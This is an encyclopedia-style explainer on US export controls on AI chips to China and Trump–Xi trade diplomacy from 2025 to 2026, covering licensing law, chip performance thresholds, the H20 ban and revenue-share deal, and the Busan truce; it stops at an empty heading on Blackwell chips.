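# Trump–Xi summit diplomacy and AI chip sales to China, 2025–2026

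## How the United States controls AI chip sales to China

The US Commerce Department restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China by requiring export licences. In April 2025 the second Trump administration stopped sales of a chip from Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI processors, then later allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In January 2026 it opened the way for sales of a far more powerful Nvidia chip, and in November 2026 it tightened the rules again. Over the same period Donald Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met repeatedly to maintain a truce in their countries' trade war. As of early December 2026, the truce runs to January 10, 2027.

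Dealings between Trump and Xi can fairly be called transactional summit diplomacy, in which two leaders personally trade specific concessions with little treaty text or institutional follow-up. This matters to AI policy because the United States and China lead the field, and a limit on AI that bound only one of them would achieve little. Leaders who can settle chips and tariffs between themselves might also be able to agree on limits on AI, but anything they settle this way could collapse at the next quarrel. Judging which is more likely requires some knowledge of how the chip controls work.

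### Why governments reach for chips

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers train it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it on thousands of chips for weeks or months, adjusting the weights as they go. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, requires more computing for every answer. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplication and addition on a vast scale. AI chips do many of these operations at the same time, while an ordinary processor would take far too long.

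Besides chips, developers need data, algorithms and skilled people, but governments struggle to control these. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and people travel and publish. Chips are easier to control because they are physical goods, a handful of companies design the best ones, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes most of them. Officials can count them, require permits and stop shipments at ports.

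The controls have gaps. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge of them, cited credible reports in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China. A firm in Shanghai, for example, can rent a chip in Malaysia without the chip entering China.

BIS justified the controls by arguing that models trained on these chips could help China design weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, and could speed up military planning and logistics. It also listed automatic target recognition, guidance for hypersonic weapons and cyber attacks as possible uses. The stated aim was to slow China's military modernisation, not its progress in AI itself.

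### The licensing system

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Before that, Congress had let the older statute lapse, and presidents kept export controls in force for most of 24 years by declaring national emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service report *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021). The 2018 Act has no expiry date, so an administration does not need Congress to renew it.

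The Act covers "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Under the United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019), the Commerce Secretary keeps a list of controlled items and requires licences to export them. An export licence is government permission to ship a controlled item to a named buyer. Whether a sale needs one depends on the item, destination, buyer and use. The Secretary can attach conditions to a licence, suspend it or revoke it.

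Officials review license applications under a policy that is separate from the list of controlled chips. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse an application unless the applicant shows a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits against stated conditions. The review policy can matter more than the list, because changing it can turn a near-certain refusal into a possible approval even if the chip stays on the list and the technical thresholds stay the same. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made such a change for Nvidia's H200 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval.

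Within nine days of registering a license application, the Commerce Department must act on it or refer it to other departments. Defense, State and Energy may all review it, and each has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. A department that does not respond is treated as having no objection. Fergusson and colleagues explain that if the departments disagree, the case moves up from a working committee to a committee of assistant secretaries, and then to a board of cabinet secretaries that votes by majority. A member who loses that vote can appeal to the President. The departments must finish their part of the process within 90 days, but the President has no deadline for deciding an appeal.

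The executive branch can change nearly all of the relevant export controls without Congress. Congress exempted export controls from the main requirements of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies publish a proposed rule, take comments and defend the final rule in court. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can therefore issue a final rule that takes effect the same day. Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, according to JD Supra, and BIS had a rule in force on January 15, 2026.

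The Commerce Department can also restrict sales without issuing a rule. The Act lets the Secretary inform a single company, "individually by specific notice", that a product now needs a licence. The restriction takes effect when the company receives the letter. The H20 ban of April 2025 began this way.

BIS does not have to write the rules it issues. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it described its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

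Congress has a limited role. The President must notify the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees in advance of any proposed change to the regulations and explain the reasons, but the Act gives the committees no power to block it. Congress also required 30 days' notice before any licence for countries that the State Department has named as supporters of terrorism, but China is not one of them. Licence files are confidential unless the Secretary finds that publication serves the national interest, although the chair or senior minority member of a responsible committee can ask to see them. This confidentiality is one reason public figures on licensed chips are scarce.

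The firmest limits are on what the government can charge exporters. Congress barred any fee for submitting, processing or considering a licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Both provisions bear on the administration's demand for a percentage of chip sales.

By contrast, the Act defines the purposes of export controls broadly. Congress told presidents to restrict items that would add significantly to another country's military potential in ways that harm American security. It also listed carrying out foreign policy as an aim, and a president could arguably justify a summit bargain on that ground.

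### The controls of 2022 and 2023, and the diffusion rule

Trump inherited export controls that the Biden administration introduced in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) imposed licence requirements on advanced computing chips and computers containing them, and restricted items bound for supercomputers in China. The rule initially covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling China the A800 and H800, which kept the arithmetic speed of its restricted chips but exchanged data more slowly.

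BIS closed that route in October 2023. It wrote that it had learned that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The new rule dropped data exchange as a test and kept the existing performance threshold, according to the National Law Review. It also added a second test, performance density, which is a chip's performance score divided by the area of its silicon in square millimetres. Without this test, a buyer could get around the limit by using more small chips that together matched a restricted large one.

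The 2023 rule applied a presumption of denial to China and other countries under an American arms embargo. It covered companies headquartered in those countries even when they bought through an office elsewhere, and it extended the licence requirement to many third countries through which chips might be diverted.

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion" rule to regulate the spread of advanced AI worldwide. The rule widened the existing chip controls, capped the total computing power that many countries could import, and for the first time controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *BIS Paves the Way for Chip Exports to China*, 2026). The announcement ended the rule in practice, but in late August 2026 the Export Administration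 Regulations still contained instructions for exporters shipping to a country with a "per-country TPP allocation", apparently left over from the rule. The China controls of 2022 and 2023 stayed in force.

### How the rules measure a chip

TPP stands for total processing performance, the score on which these controls turn. The formula in the 2023 rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

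MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Manufacturers count each step as two operations, so the formula includes a factor of 2. In practice, one can multiply the speed on the data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers the chip is handling. Chips work faster on shorter numbers, and multiplying by length puts the formats on one scale. If the formats give different scores, the highest counts. A chip reaches the 2023 threshold of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

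A chip's data sheet may list a higher speed than the one BIS counts. NVIDIA (2023) lists the H200, the strongest chip of its Hopper generation, at 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A footnote marks this figure "With sparsity," meaning that the chip skips multiplications by zero. BIS counts only dense arithmetic, which does not skip them, and for this chip that halves the figure to 1,979. The H200's TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,830.

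The H20, which Nvidia designed for China after the 2023 rule, performs 296 trillion operations, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024). Its TPP is therefore 2,368. Alpha One Index's *AI Data Center GPU Specifications* lists the B200, part of the Blackwell generation that followed Hopper, at 9,000 trillion. That figure appears to include sparsity, so the dense rate is about 4,500 trillion and the TPP about 36,000.

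| Chip | Dense 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.35 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 4,500 | about 36,000 | 7.5 | 8.0 |

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just short of the lower tier of the 2023 rule, which covered chips below the main threshold. An exporter could send a data-centre chip in that tier to China only after notifying BIS and waiting 25 days for objections. A chip entered the tier with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it missed the first test by 32 points of TPP and the second by 0.3 points of density. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis,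 in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips*, described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line". The H20 needed no licence until April 2025.

### Why memory matters separately

TPP measures only arithmetic. A chip also has to read the numbers it works on from memory, and memory bandwidth is the rate at which it can do so.

In training, the chip processes many pieces of text together and uses each weight many times per read from memory, so arithmetic speed tends to be the limit. In inference, a language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the chip must read essentially all of the model's weights for each token. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most about 57 tokens a second for a single user. Its arithmetic speed would allow about 2,100, so nearly all of its calculating power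 sits idle, and adding more would not produce tokens any faster.

By the same calculation, the H100 produces 48 tokens, despite having almost seven times the H20's TPP. The H20 was therefore a stronger chip than its score implied. SemiAnalysis put one of Nvidia's new China chips more than 20 percent ahead of the H100 at running language models, which is roughly consistent with the H20's 19 percent advantage in bandwidth. The calculation somewhat overstates the H20's performance relative to the H100, because a busy service answers many users at once and shares each fetch among them. As the batch grows, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck again. The H20 remained a weak chip for training large models.

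The H100 and H200 are a clearer example because their TPP is identical. The H200 has more memory (141 gigabytes against 80) and reads it faster, and NVIDIA advertises twice the inference performance. That figure is the vendor's own, and the H200 handled larger batches in the tests behind it, but the ability to handle larger batches is one benefit of extra memory.

The 2023 thresholds did not cover memory bandwidth. In January 2026, BIS set ceilings for case-by-case review at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which admit the H200 and exclude the B200. Leaving bandwidth out of the 2023 thresholds probably weakens the controls more now than it did then. Developers increasingly train models by having them attempt problems many times and reinforcing what worked, and generating those attempts is inference, which depends heavily on memory bandwidth.

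### A chip concession, a trade truce and a limit on AI

News coverage of the summits often runs these together, and the case for or against leader-to-leader deals depends on keeping them apart.

A chip concession is a decision by Washington to license chip sales that it could refuse. It changes how much computing power Chinese companies can buy. It need not involve any promise from Beijing, and the administration can withdraw it through the same quick procedures it used to grant it.

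In a trade truce, each government temporarily holds off tariffs and export restrictions that it has threatened or imposed, as long as the other does the same. Under the truce that Trump and Xi reached in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025, Washington suspended its affiliates rule, an export control that had extended restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by them. Washington can still tighten chip controls during a truce. Outlook India reported in *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) that the November 2026 tightening came as Trump was preparing for talks with Xi.

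An agreed limit on AI restricts what both countries build or do with it. It could be as narrow as a promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions, or as broad as a cap or halt on frontier development. Export controls are no substitute for such an agreement, because one country imposes them on the other without restricting its own laboratories. Selling more chips to China could work against a cap by adding to the computing power it would have to limit, unless China agreed to the cap in exchange for the chips.

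Checking compliance is also harder. Officials can count chips at a dock, but to know whether a rival's laboratory has stayed under a ceiling, they would need access to its data centres or a reliable way to measure from outside. Licence conditions help a little because they can require a Chinese buyer to secure its facility and screen its remote users, but they bind the buyer, not the Chinese government.

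## The H20 ban, its reversal and the 15 percent payment, April to September 2025

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Nvidia (2025) disclosed the notice to investors six days later. The requirement covered sales to China, Hong Kong, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo, and to companies headquartered there or with an ultimate parent there. It also applied to any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two.

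This wording targeted the H20's fast memory, which the 2023 thresholds did not cover. Officials told Nvidia they were worried that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. According to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, one policy group believed that Tencent had put H20s into a data centre where it trained a large model, and that this probably broke the existing limits on supercomputers. That was the group's inference, not a finding by regulators.

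On April 14 the government added that the licence requirement would last indefinitely. It worked as a ban because the Commerce Department issued no H20 licences until August. Nvidia's finance chief said in a call transcribed by VectorShift that the company had no grace period to sell its inventory.

Nvidia first expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and purchase commitments. In its results for the quarter ending April 27, Nvidia (2025) put the charge at $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s before the notice and could not ship another $2.5 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had saved about $1 billion by reusing materials. An analyst told the magazine that buyers outside China would choose better chips, and that discounting the H20 heavily could hurt sales of Nvidia's other chips. AMD (2025), Nvidia's main American rival, recorded $800 million in second-quarter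 charges on the MI308, its own chip for China.

### Tariffs, rare earths and the talks in Geneva and London

The notice came in the week the trade war escalated most sharply. On April 2 Trump had announced a 34 percent tariff on Chinese goods, on top of the 20 percent he had imposed earlier in the year. Beijing matched the 34 percent, and on April 4 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earth elements and the magnets made from them. Carmakers and weapons manufacturers need these magnets for motors and guidance systems, and China makes about 90 percent of the world's supply. By April 12 American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145 percent and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125 percent.

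Each government now required licenses for exports that the other could not easily replace. Either could restrict those exports by processing applications slowly, without announcing an embargo.

Negotiators met in Geneva on May 10 and 11. Each side cut its tariffs by 115 percentage points for 90 days, and China promised to suspend or remove the non-tariff measures it had taken against the United States since April 2. The truce was in trouble within three weeks. American officials accused Beijing of holding back rare-earth licences, and Ford stopped production at a Chicago plant for a week because it had run out of magnets. Chinese officials objected to new American guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate US export controls. In late May Washington restricted sales to China of chip-design software and jet-engine parts.

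Trump and Xi spoke by phone on June 5, and their negotiators met in London on June 9 and 10. There they agreed on a framework to carry out the Geneva deal. China would approve rare-earth exports, and the United States would lift the restrictions it had imposed in response. The H20 ban predated the Geneva talks, and American officials did not publicly list it among the measures they would lift.

### Huang's lobbying and the July assurance

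Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued against the controls for years. He believed they shut American companies out of the market and encouraged Chinese companies to develop alternatives (Fortune, 2025). In May Nvidia warned that it could miss out on a $50 billion market in China, according to Computer Weekly. *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher, 2025) describes intense lobbying by Huang before the reversal, including meetings at the White House and in Beijing.

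Nvidia announced the reversal itself on July 14. The government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", the company wrote in a blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), and Huang repeated the news on Chinese state television. The H20 still needed a licence, so the Commerce Department could resume refusing applications without changing a rule.

Approval took several more weeks. The government began reviewing applications in late July and had started issuing licences by August 8, a US official told Reuters (*US licenses Nvidia to export chips to China*, 2025). Huang had visited Trump again shortly before, according to heise online's *USA grants first licenses for export of Nvidia GPUs to China*.

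Officials gave different reasons for the reversal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tied it to rare earths on July 15, saying, "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets." Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the H20 controls had been a bargaining tool in Geneva and London, as part of a wider set of exchanges. In June, however, he had told Congress that there was no trade of chips for rare earths. China's commerce ministry said Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative, and did not mention giving anything in return. In August Trump gave another reason, saying the H20 was "obsolete".

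If Lutnick was right, Beijing had already traded magnets for the H20 and could treat a new ban as a breach, whereas on the Chinese ministry's account Washington had allowed the sales without getting anything in return and could stop them. The timing is inconclusive, because the assurance came five weeks after the London talks and within days of a meeting between Huang and Trump. Both the trade talks and the lobbying probably played a part. Without a published text covering the H20, neither government could show what the other had promised.

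Former officials who had run the controls were also concerned about exchanging national security decisions for trade concessions or revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. They pointed out that earlier U.S. administrations had rejected Chinese attempts to negotiate on those terms.

### Dependence or denial

Lutnick also said in July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology, but not Nvidia's best chips.

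The supposed addiction is to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which programmers use to write AI code for its chips. Moving that code to another maker's chips takes time and money. If Chinese companies can buy only Huawei chips, they have to move their code, and Huawei gains revenue and thousands of engineers who find the faults in its tools. The effects could reach beyond China, because Chinese laboratories release many of the most popular open models, which anyone can download and run. In its quarterly report, Nvidia (2025) warned investors that it could lose influence with developers if the most widely adopted open models were built or run on competitors' platforms.

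Nvidia presented its commercial interest as a national one. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) in August, finance chief Colette Kress argued that American AI technology could become "the world standard" if companies were free to compete globally, and asked the government to approve Blackwell chips for China. Huang praised Trump in September for wanting to "maximize exports", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia CEO Mum on Export Licenses, Calls for Fewer Controls* (2025).

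Opponents of the sales thought Chinese developers were short of computing power above all. In late July, twenty former officials and policy specialists, including Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged Lutnick to restore the ban. They argued that the H20 was a powerful chip for inference and would speed up China's most advanced AI work. The Tax Policy Center also expected the sales to accelerate military and commercial AI in China. The sales also threatened American buyers' supply. Dong (2026) noted in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that TSMC's capacity was severely constrained, so producing more chips for China would displace other customers' orders.

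Much of this disagreement depends on how quickly Huawei could replace the H20. If Huawei could not make enough good chips, a ban would leave Chinese laboratories short for years, and H20 sales would relieve the shortage. If it could, a ban would cost Nvidia billions and achieve little. In August, the Progressive Policy Institute listed among the unsettled questions whether the 2022 controls had slowed Chinese technology or sped up Huawei's chip programme.

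Another weakness in the case for keeping China dependent on American technology was that it needed Beijing's cooperation. Chinese engineers might prefer CUDA, but their government could tell them to use something else. The April ban had given Beijing a good reason to do so by showing that Washington could cut off supply overnight, and that reason remained after Washington lifted the ban three months later.

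### The 15 percent arrangement

On August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported that the two companies had agreed to pay the US 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China to secure export licences, citing a person familiar with the deal (*Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). Trump confirmed Nvidia's part at a news conference the next day but did not mention AMD, according to NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15%* (2025). He said he had asked Huang for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down. He also said that if he was going to release the chip, he wanted Huang "to pay us as a country something".

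The National (2025) reported that White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt said the administration might apply similar terms to other companies and products. Bessent presented the deal as a model for other industries. Trump said he would not make such a deal for Blackwell, then added that he might if Nvidia "enhanced it in a negative way", meaning made it slower.

A revenue share fits poorly with the purpose of export controls. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger the H20 poses to American security, and if the chip poses none, there is little reason to require a licence. Gordon (2025) wrote in *U.S.-China chip war* that the deal had redefined Washington's export control policy. The revenue share also fits poorly with the argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology. The Tax Policy Center pointed out that the charge would raise the price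 of American chips in China and make them less competitive. The center cited a Wall Street estimate that the government would receive about $2 billion, which would require sales of around $13 billion.

### The constitutional ban on taxing exports

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any tax or duty on goods "exported from any State". To show that the 15 percent payment violates it, a challenger would have to establish three things.

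The payment is best classified as a tax, not a user fee. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) defines a user fee as compensation for government services, facilities or benefits. For example, a port can charge a ship for using its dock. Courts are less likely to accept a charge as a user fee if it rises with the quantity or value of the goods or bears little relation to the services the exporter used. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports that Congress had called a user fee, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?*. The 15 percent payment rises in proportion to sales, while reviewing a licence for a large order need not cost much more than for a small one. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve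 University, told Fortune (2025) that he did not see how anyone could call the payment a user fee.

The tax must also fall on exporting. The Supreme Court has allowed a general corporate income tax even when the company paying it was mainly an exporter. It has rejected taxes on export shipping documents and on insurance for export voyages because these directly burdened exporting. The 15 percent payment applied only to sales in China, so it looks much more like the taxes the Court rejected. The government could argue that it was taxing revenue, not the chips, but CSIS, a Washington think tank, judged in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that courts would probably not accept the distinction.

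The Constitution's Export Clause covers only goods exported "from any State", which makes the payment harder to challenge. TSMC makes H20s in Taiwan, and Nvidia can ship them to China without their entering the United States. American export controls still apply to them, but they may not count as exports from a state. Dong found that some cases support this narrow reading and that the Supreme Court has not directly ruled on it. The Cato Institute, which opposed the deal, also thought the constitutional case was weaker for such chips. A challenge could well fail for the H20, even though the payment otherwise has most features of an export tax.

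### The bar on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act prohibits any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application, regardless of where the chip comes from. A challenger would argue that a required payment to the government is a fee, and that Nvidia agreed to this one to get licences. Trump's description of the bargain supports both points.

The government's best reply would be that Congress meant to stop the Commerce Department from charging for paperwork, and that a share of later sales is separate from the licensing process. Former officials were doubtful. Thea Kendler, who had overseen export licensing under Biden, called the legal authority "murky, even if these are side deals" in Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). The words "in connection with" are broad, and seem to cover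 a payment made to obtain a licence. But no court appears to have interpreted the provision, according to the Congressional Research Service. House members raised this objection and the constitutional one in a September letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025).

Dong adds that only Congress can impose taxes, so the president could not create this one even if the Export Clause allowed it. Congress could amend the Export Control Reform Act to permit the payments, but it cannot authorise a tax that the Export Clause forbids.

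Either objection is hard to bring before a judge. Nvidia and AMD had little reason to sue, since the government could refuse the licences if it lost. Dong argues that others could bring a case, including rival chipmakers, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and states that would lose tax revenue. Most of these plaintiffs would need to show that the payment had led to the licences that harmed them. Trump's remarks support that claim, but the July assurance weakens it, because Nvidia announced that licences were coming almost a month before anyone reported a payment. In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in Delaware, arguing that the Act prohibits such payments. They asked for access to company records and did not seek to undo the arrangement.

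The administration said little publicly to answer the legal objections. Leavitt said on August 12 that the Commerce Department was still working out the details, including the legal ones. Trump defended the arrangement as a good bargain rather than on legal grounds.

Kress told Bloomberg in late August that Nvidia had its licences and owed nothing until it saw "a true regulatory document" (Crouse, 2025, *Nvidia Awaits Rules on US Plan to Take 15% of China Sales*). Her position suggests that the licences were valid without the payment, which would help the government argue that the payment was a separate deal. The government could have published a rule for Nvidia to comply with, but opponents could then have challenged it. Nvidia warned investors that the payments could lead to litigation.

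### Beijing's reaction and the sales that followed

By the time the first licences arrived, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from using the H20. On July 31 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained "back doors" that would let someone track it or shut it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any. The suspicion had some basis, since members of Congress had proposed requiring location checks in exported chips, but the regulator did not publish evidence that the H20 contained such a feature.

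In August, news organisations reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work. Some also reported that Lutnick's remark about addiction had insulted senior officials. In September, the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The authorities issued much of this guidance privately, so it is hard to tell advice from orders. They may have feared sabotage, wanted customers for Huawei, hoped that Washington would offer a better chip, or had several of these motives.

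Nvidia's filings show how little it sold:

| Nvidia's fiscal quarter | H20 revenue | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ending April 27, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Sales before the April 9 notice |
| Ending July 27, 2025 | about $650 million | No sales to customers based in China |
| Ending October 26, 2025 | about $50 million | Sales under the August licences |

The $650 million came from one customer outside China, so the H20 did have some market elsewhere, despite Nvidia's earlier statements. In August Kress had said that Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s to China in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. Actual shipments were at most 2.5 percent of that. According to TrendForce, she said in November that large orders had never materialised because of geopolitical tensions and growing competition in China.

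Washington had therefore made a concession that Beijing largely declined to use. This is some evidence against Lutnick's account, since a government that had bargained hard for the H20 would have had less reason to discourage companies from buying it. Chinese negotiators may still have wanted the restriction lifted more than they wanted the chip, because lifting it set a precedent that could help China buy better chips later.

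The government's 15 percent share of $50 million in sales would have been $7.5 million, compared with the $2 billion the Wall Street firm had projected. In November, Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q* (2025) still recorded only an "expectation" among officials that the government would receive "15% or more" of licensed sales, with no regulation requiring it.

AMD eventually sold more under its licences than Nvidia had. In December its chief executive, Lisa Su, said AMD was prepared to pay the 15 percent if it shipped MI308s (BNN Bloomberg, *AMD chief says company ready to pay 15 per cent tax*, 2025). AMD reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. The government's share would have been around $59 million, but it is unclear whether AMD paid it. In January 2026, when the administration set terms for the more powerful H200, it raised the rate to 25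 percent and collected the money through an import tariff.

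## The Busan summit and the H200 decision, October 2025 to January 2026

The calm after the London talks ended on September 29, 2025, when the US Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to many companies it had never named. The department's Entity List names foreign organisations that officials have reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to send controlled American goods to a listed organisation, and the Bureau of Industry and Security generally reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

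Until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its affiliates rule in 2025, a listed company could set up a subsidiary and buy through it. The restrictions covered a branch office in the same country, but a legally separate company could keep buying until BIS found it and listed it too. In *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), BIS officials complained of the time they spent pursuing such companies one at a time. The new rule covered any company in which listed organisations held at least 50 percent, directly or indirectly, alone or together. For example, it covered a company owned 30 percent by one listed firm and 25 percent by another. The Treasury already used the same test for financial sanctions.

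On October 9 China's Ministry of Commerce announced export controls that worked in much the same way. Under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), a factory outside China would need Beijing's permission to export certain magnets, parts containing them and other materials if specified Chinese rare earths made up 0.1 percent or more of the item's value. A German company selling a covered magnet assembly to an American customer would have had to apply from December 1.

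MOFCOM adopted its own 50 percent ownership test. It would in principle refuse exports to military users, foreign companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies. It would review case by case any export for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or smaller, for making advanced memory chips, or for AI research with potential military uses. Chipmakers use some of the listed materials to coat wafers with thin films of metal, so Beijing was claiming some control over advanced chip production abroad, much as Washington does through its controls on American technology.

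Trump responded the next day. He threatened to cancel his planned meeting with Xi, and hours later he announced an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and export controls on "any and all critical software" from November 1, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Announces Additional 100% China Tariff, Tech Controls* (2025). Ma (2025) noted that the threat interrupted months in which the trade war had seemed to be easing.

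### What each side suspended at Busan

Trump and Xi met in Busan on October 30. MOFCOM credited the main terms to trade negotiators who had met in Kuala Lumpur, so the leaders did not improvise the whole bargain in the room. Both governments described three exchanges:

| Subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Suspends the affiliates rule for one year | Suspends the October 9 controls for one year |
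| Tariffs | Cuts its fentanyl-related tariff by 10 percentage points and keeps 24 points of its "reciprocal" tariff suspended for another year | Adjusts its retaliatory tariffs |
| Shipping | Suspends measures against China's shipping and shipbuilding industries for one year | Suspends its countermeasures for one year |

The American measures took effect on November 10, 2025. A 10 percent reciprocal tariff stayed in place, and the threatened 100 percent tariff never took effect.

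The two governments released no joint text. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* called their separate accounts "generally consistent". That is fair for the three exchanges in the table, but the American account of everything else is much longer. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) listed China's promise to buy at least 12 million tonnes of American soybeans in the last two months of 2025 and 25 million tonnes in each of the next three years. It also listed an end to Chinese investigations of American chip companies, and steps to restart exports from the Chinese plants of the chipmaker Nexperia. MOFCOM mentioned farm trade, fentanyl and "individual cases involving relevant enterprises" in one sentence, without quantities or deadlines.

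The two governments' accounts differed most seriously on rare earths. The White House wrote that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls, and would issue general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite that amounted to removing restrictions dating back to 2023. MOFCOM promised only to suspend the measures of October 9 for a year while it studied and refined its plans. Under that wording, China could keep the April 2025 licensing system, which had stopped a Ford plant.

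China Briefing's *US and China Reach Trade Concessions Following Trump-Xi Meeting* found that Beijing had confirmed the American actions but not several of the Chinese ones. If China later bought fewer soybeans or withheld a rare-earth licence, American officials could call it a breach, and Chinese officials could reply that they had never made the promise in that form.

Most of these terms would have lapsed in November 2026. On November 9 of that year, China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls by two months, to January 10, 2027, and gave no other details, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the American deadline to the same day. China has also suspended its 2024 ban on exports of gallium,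 germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). China's ban on dual-use exports to the American military remains in force.

### A security control becomes something to trade

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule, it said the rule would prevent evasion and protect national security. The evasion problem had not changed when BIS suspended the rule six weeks later. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) gave no security reason for the pause, and said only that BIS would continue to evaluate American interests in the matter. MOFCOM was more direct, listing the suspension in the same numbered point as China's suspension of the October 9 controls. Bloomberg's *US Formally Delays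 Affiliates Rule for One Year in US-China Pact* (2025) called the delay one of the administration's "key concessions".

Officials had contradicted each other over whether they had traded the H20 for magnets, but both governments published the exchange made at Busan. After that, Beijing had good reason to think that a strong enough restriction on rare earths could get Washington to ease an American control, including one it had described as a matter of security.

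The trade is defensible because China's October controls could have stopped factories around the world, while the affiliates rule that the US suspended was six weeks old and the Entity List itself stayed in force. BIS estimated that the suspension would reduce licence applications by only 245 over the year, but that figure probably understates what the rule would have blocked, because few companies apply when they expect a refusal.

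BIS also set the rule to return automatically on November 10, 2026, unless Washington extended the suspension, so Beijing would have to keep earning extensions. The two-month extension of November 2026 kept the rule available as a bargaining tool.

It is harder to tell whether officials intended it as one from the start. The rule's docket number begins with 250509, and BIS docket numbers normally begin with a date. If this one does, the rule was in the department's system on May 9, 2025, the day before the Geneva talks opened, and officials held it for more than four months. They may have been avoiding a provocation during the talks, saving the rule for later use, or working through a long clearance process.

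### Blackwell before and after the meeting

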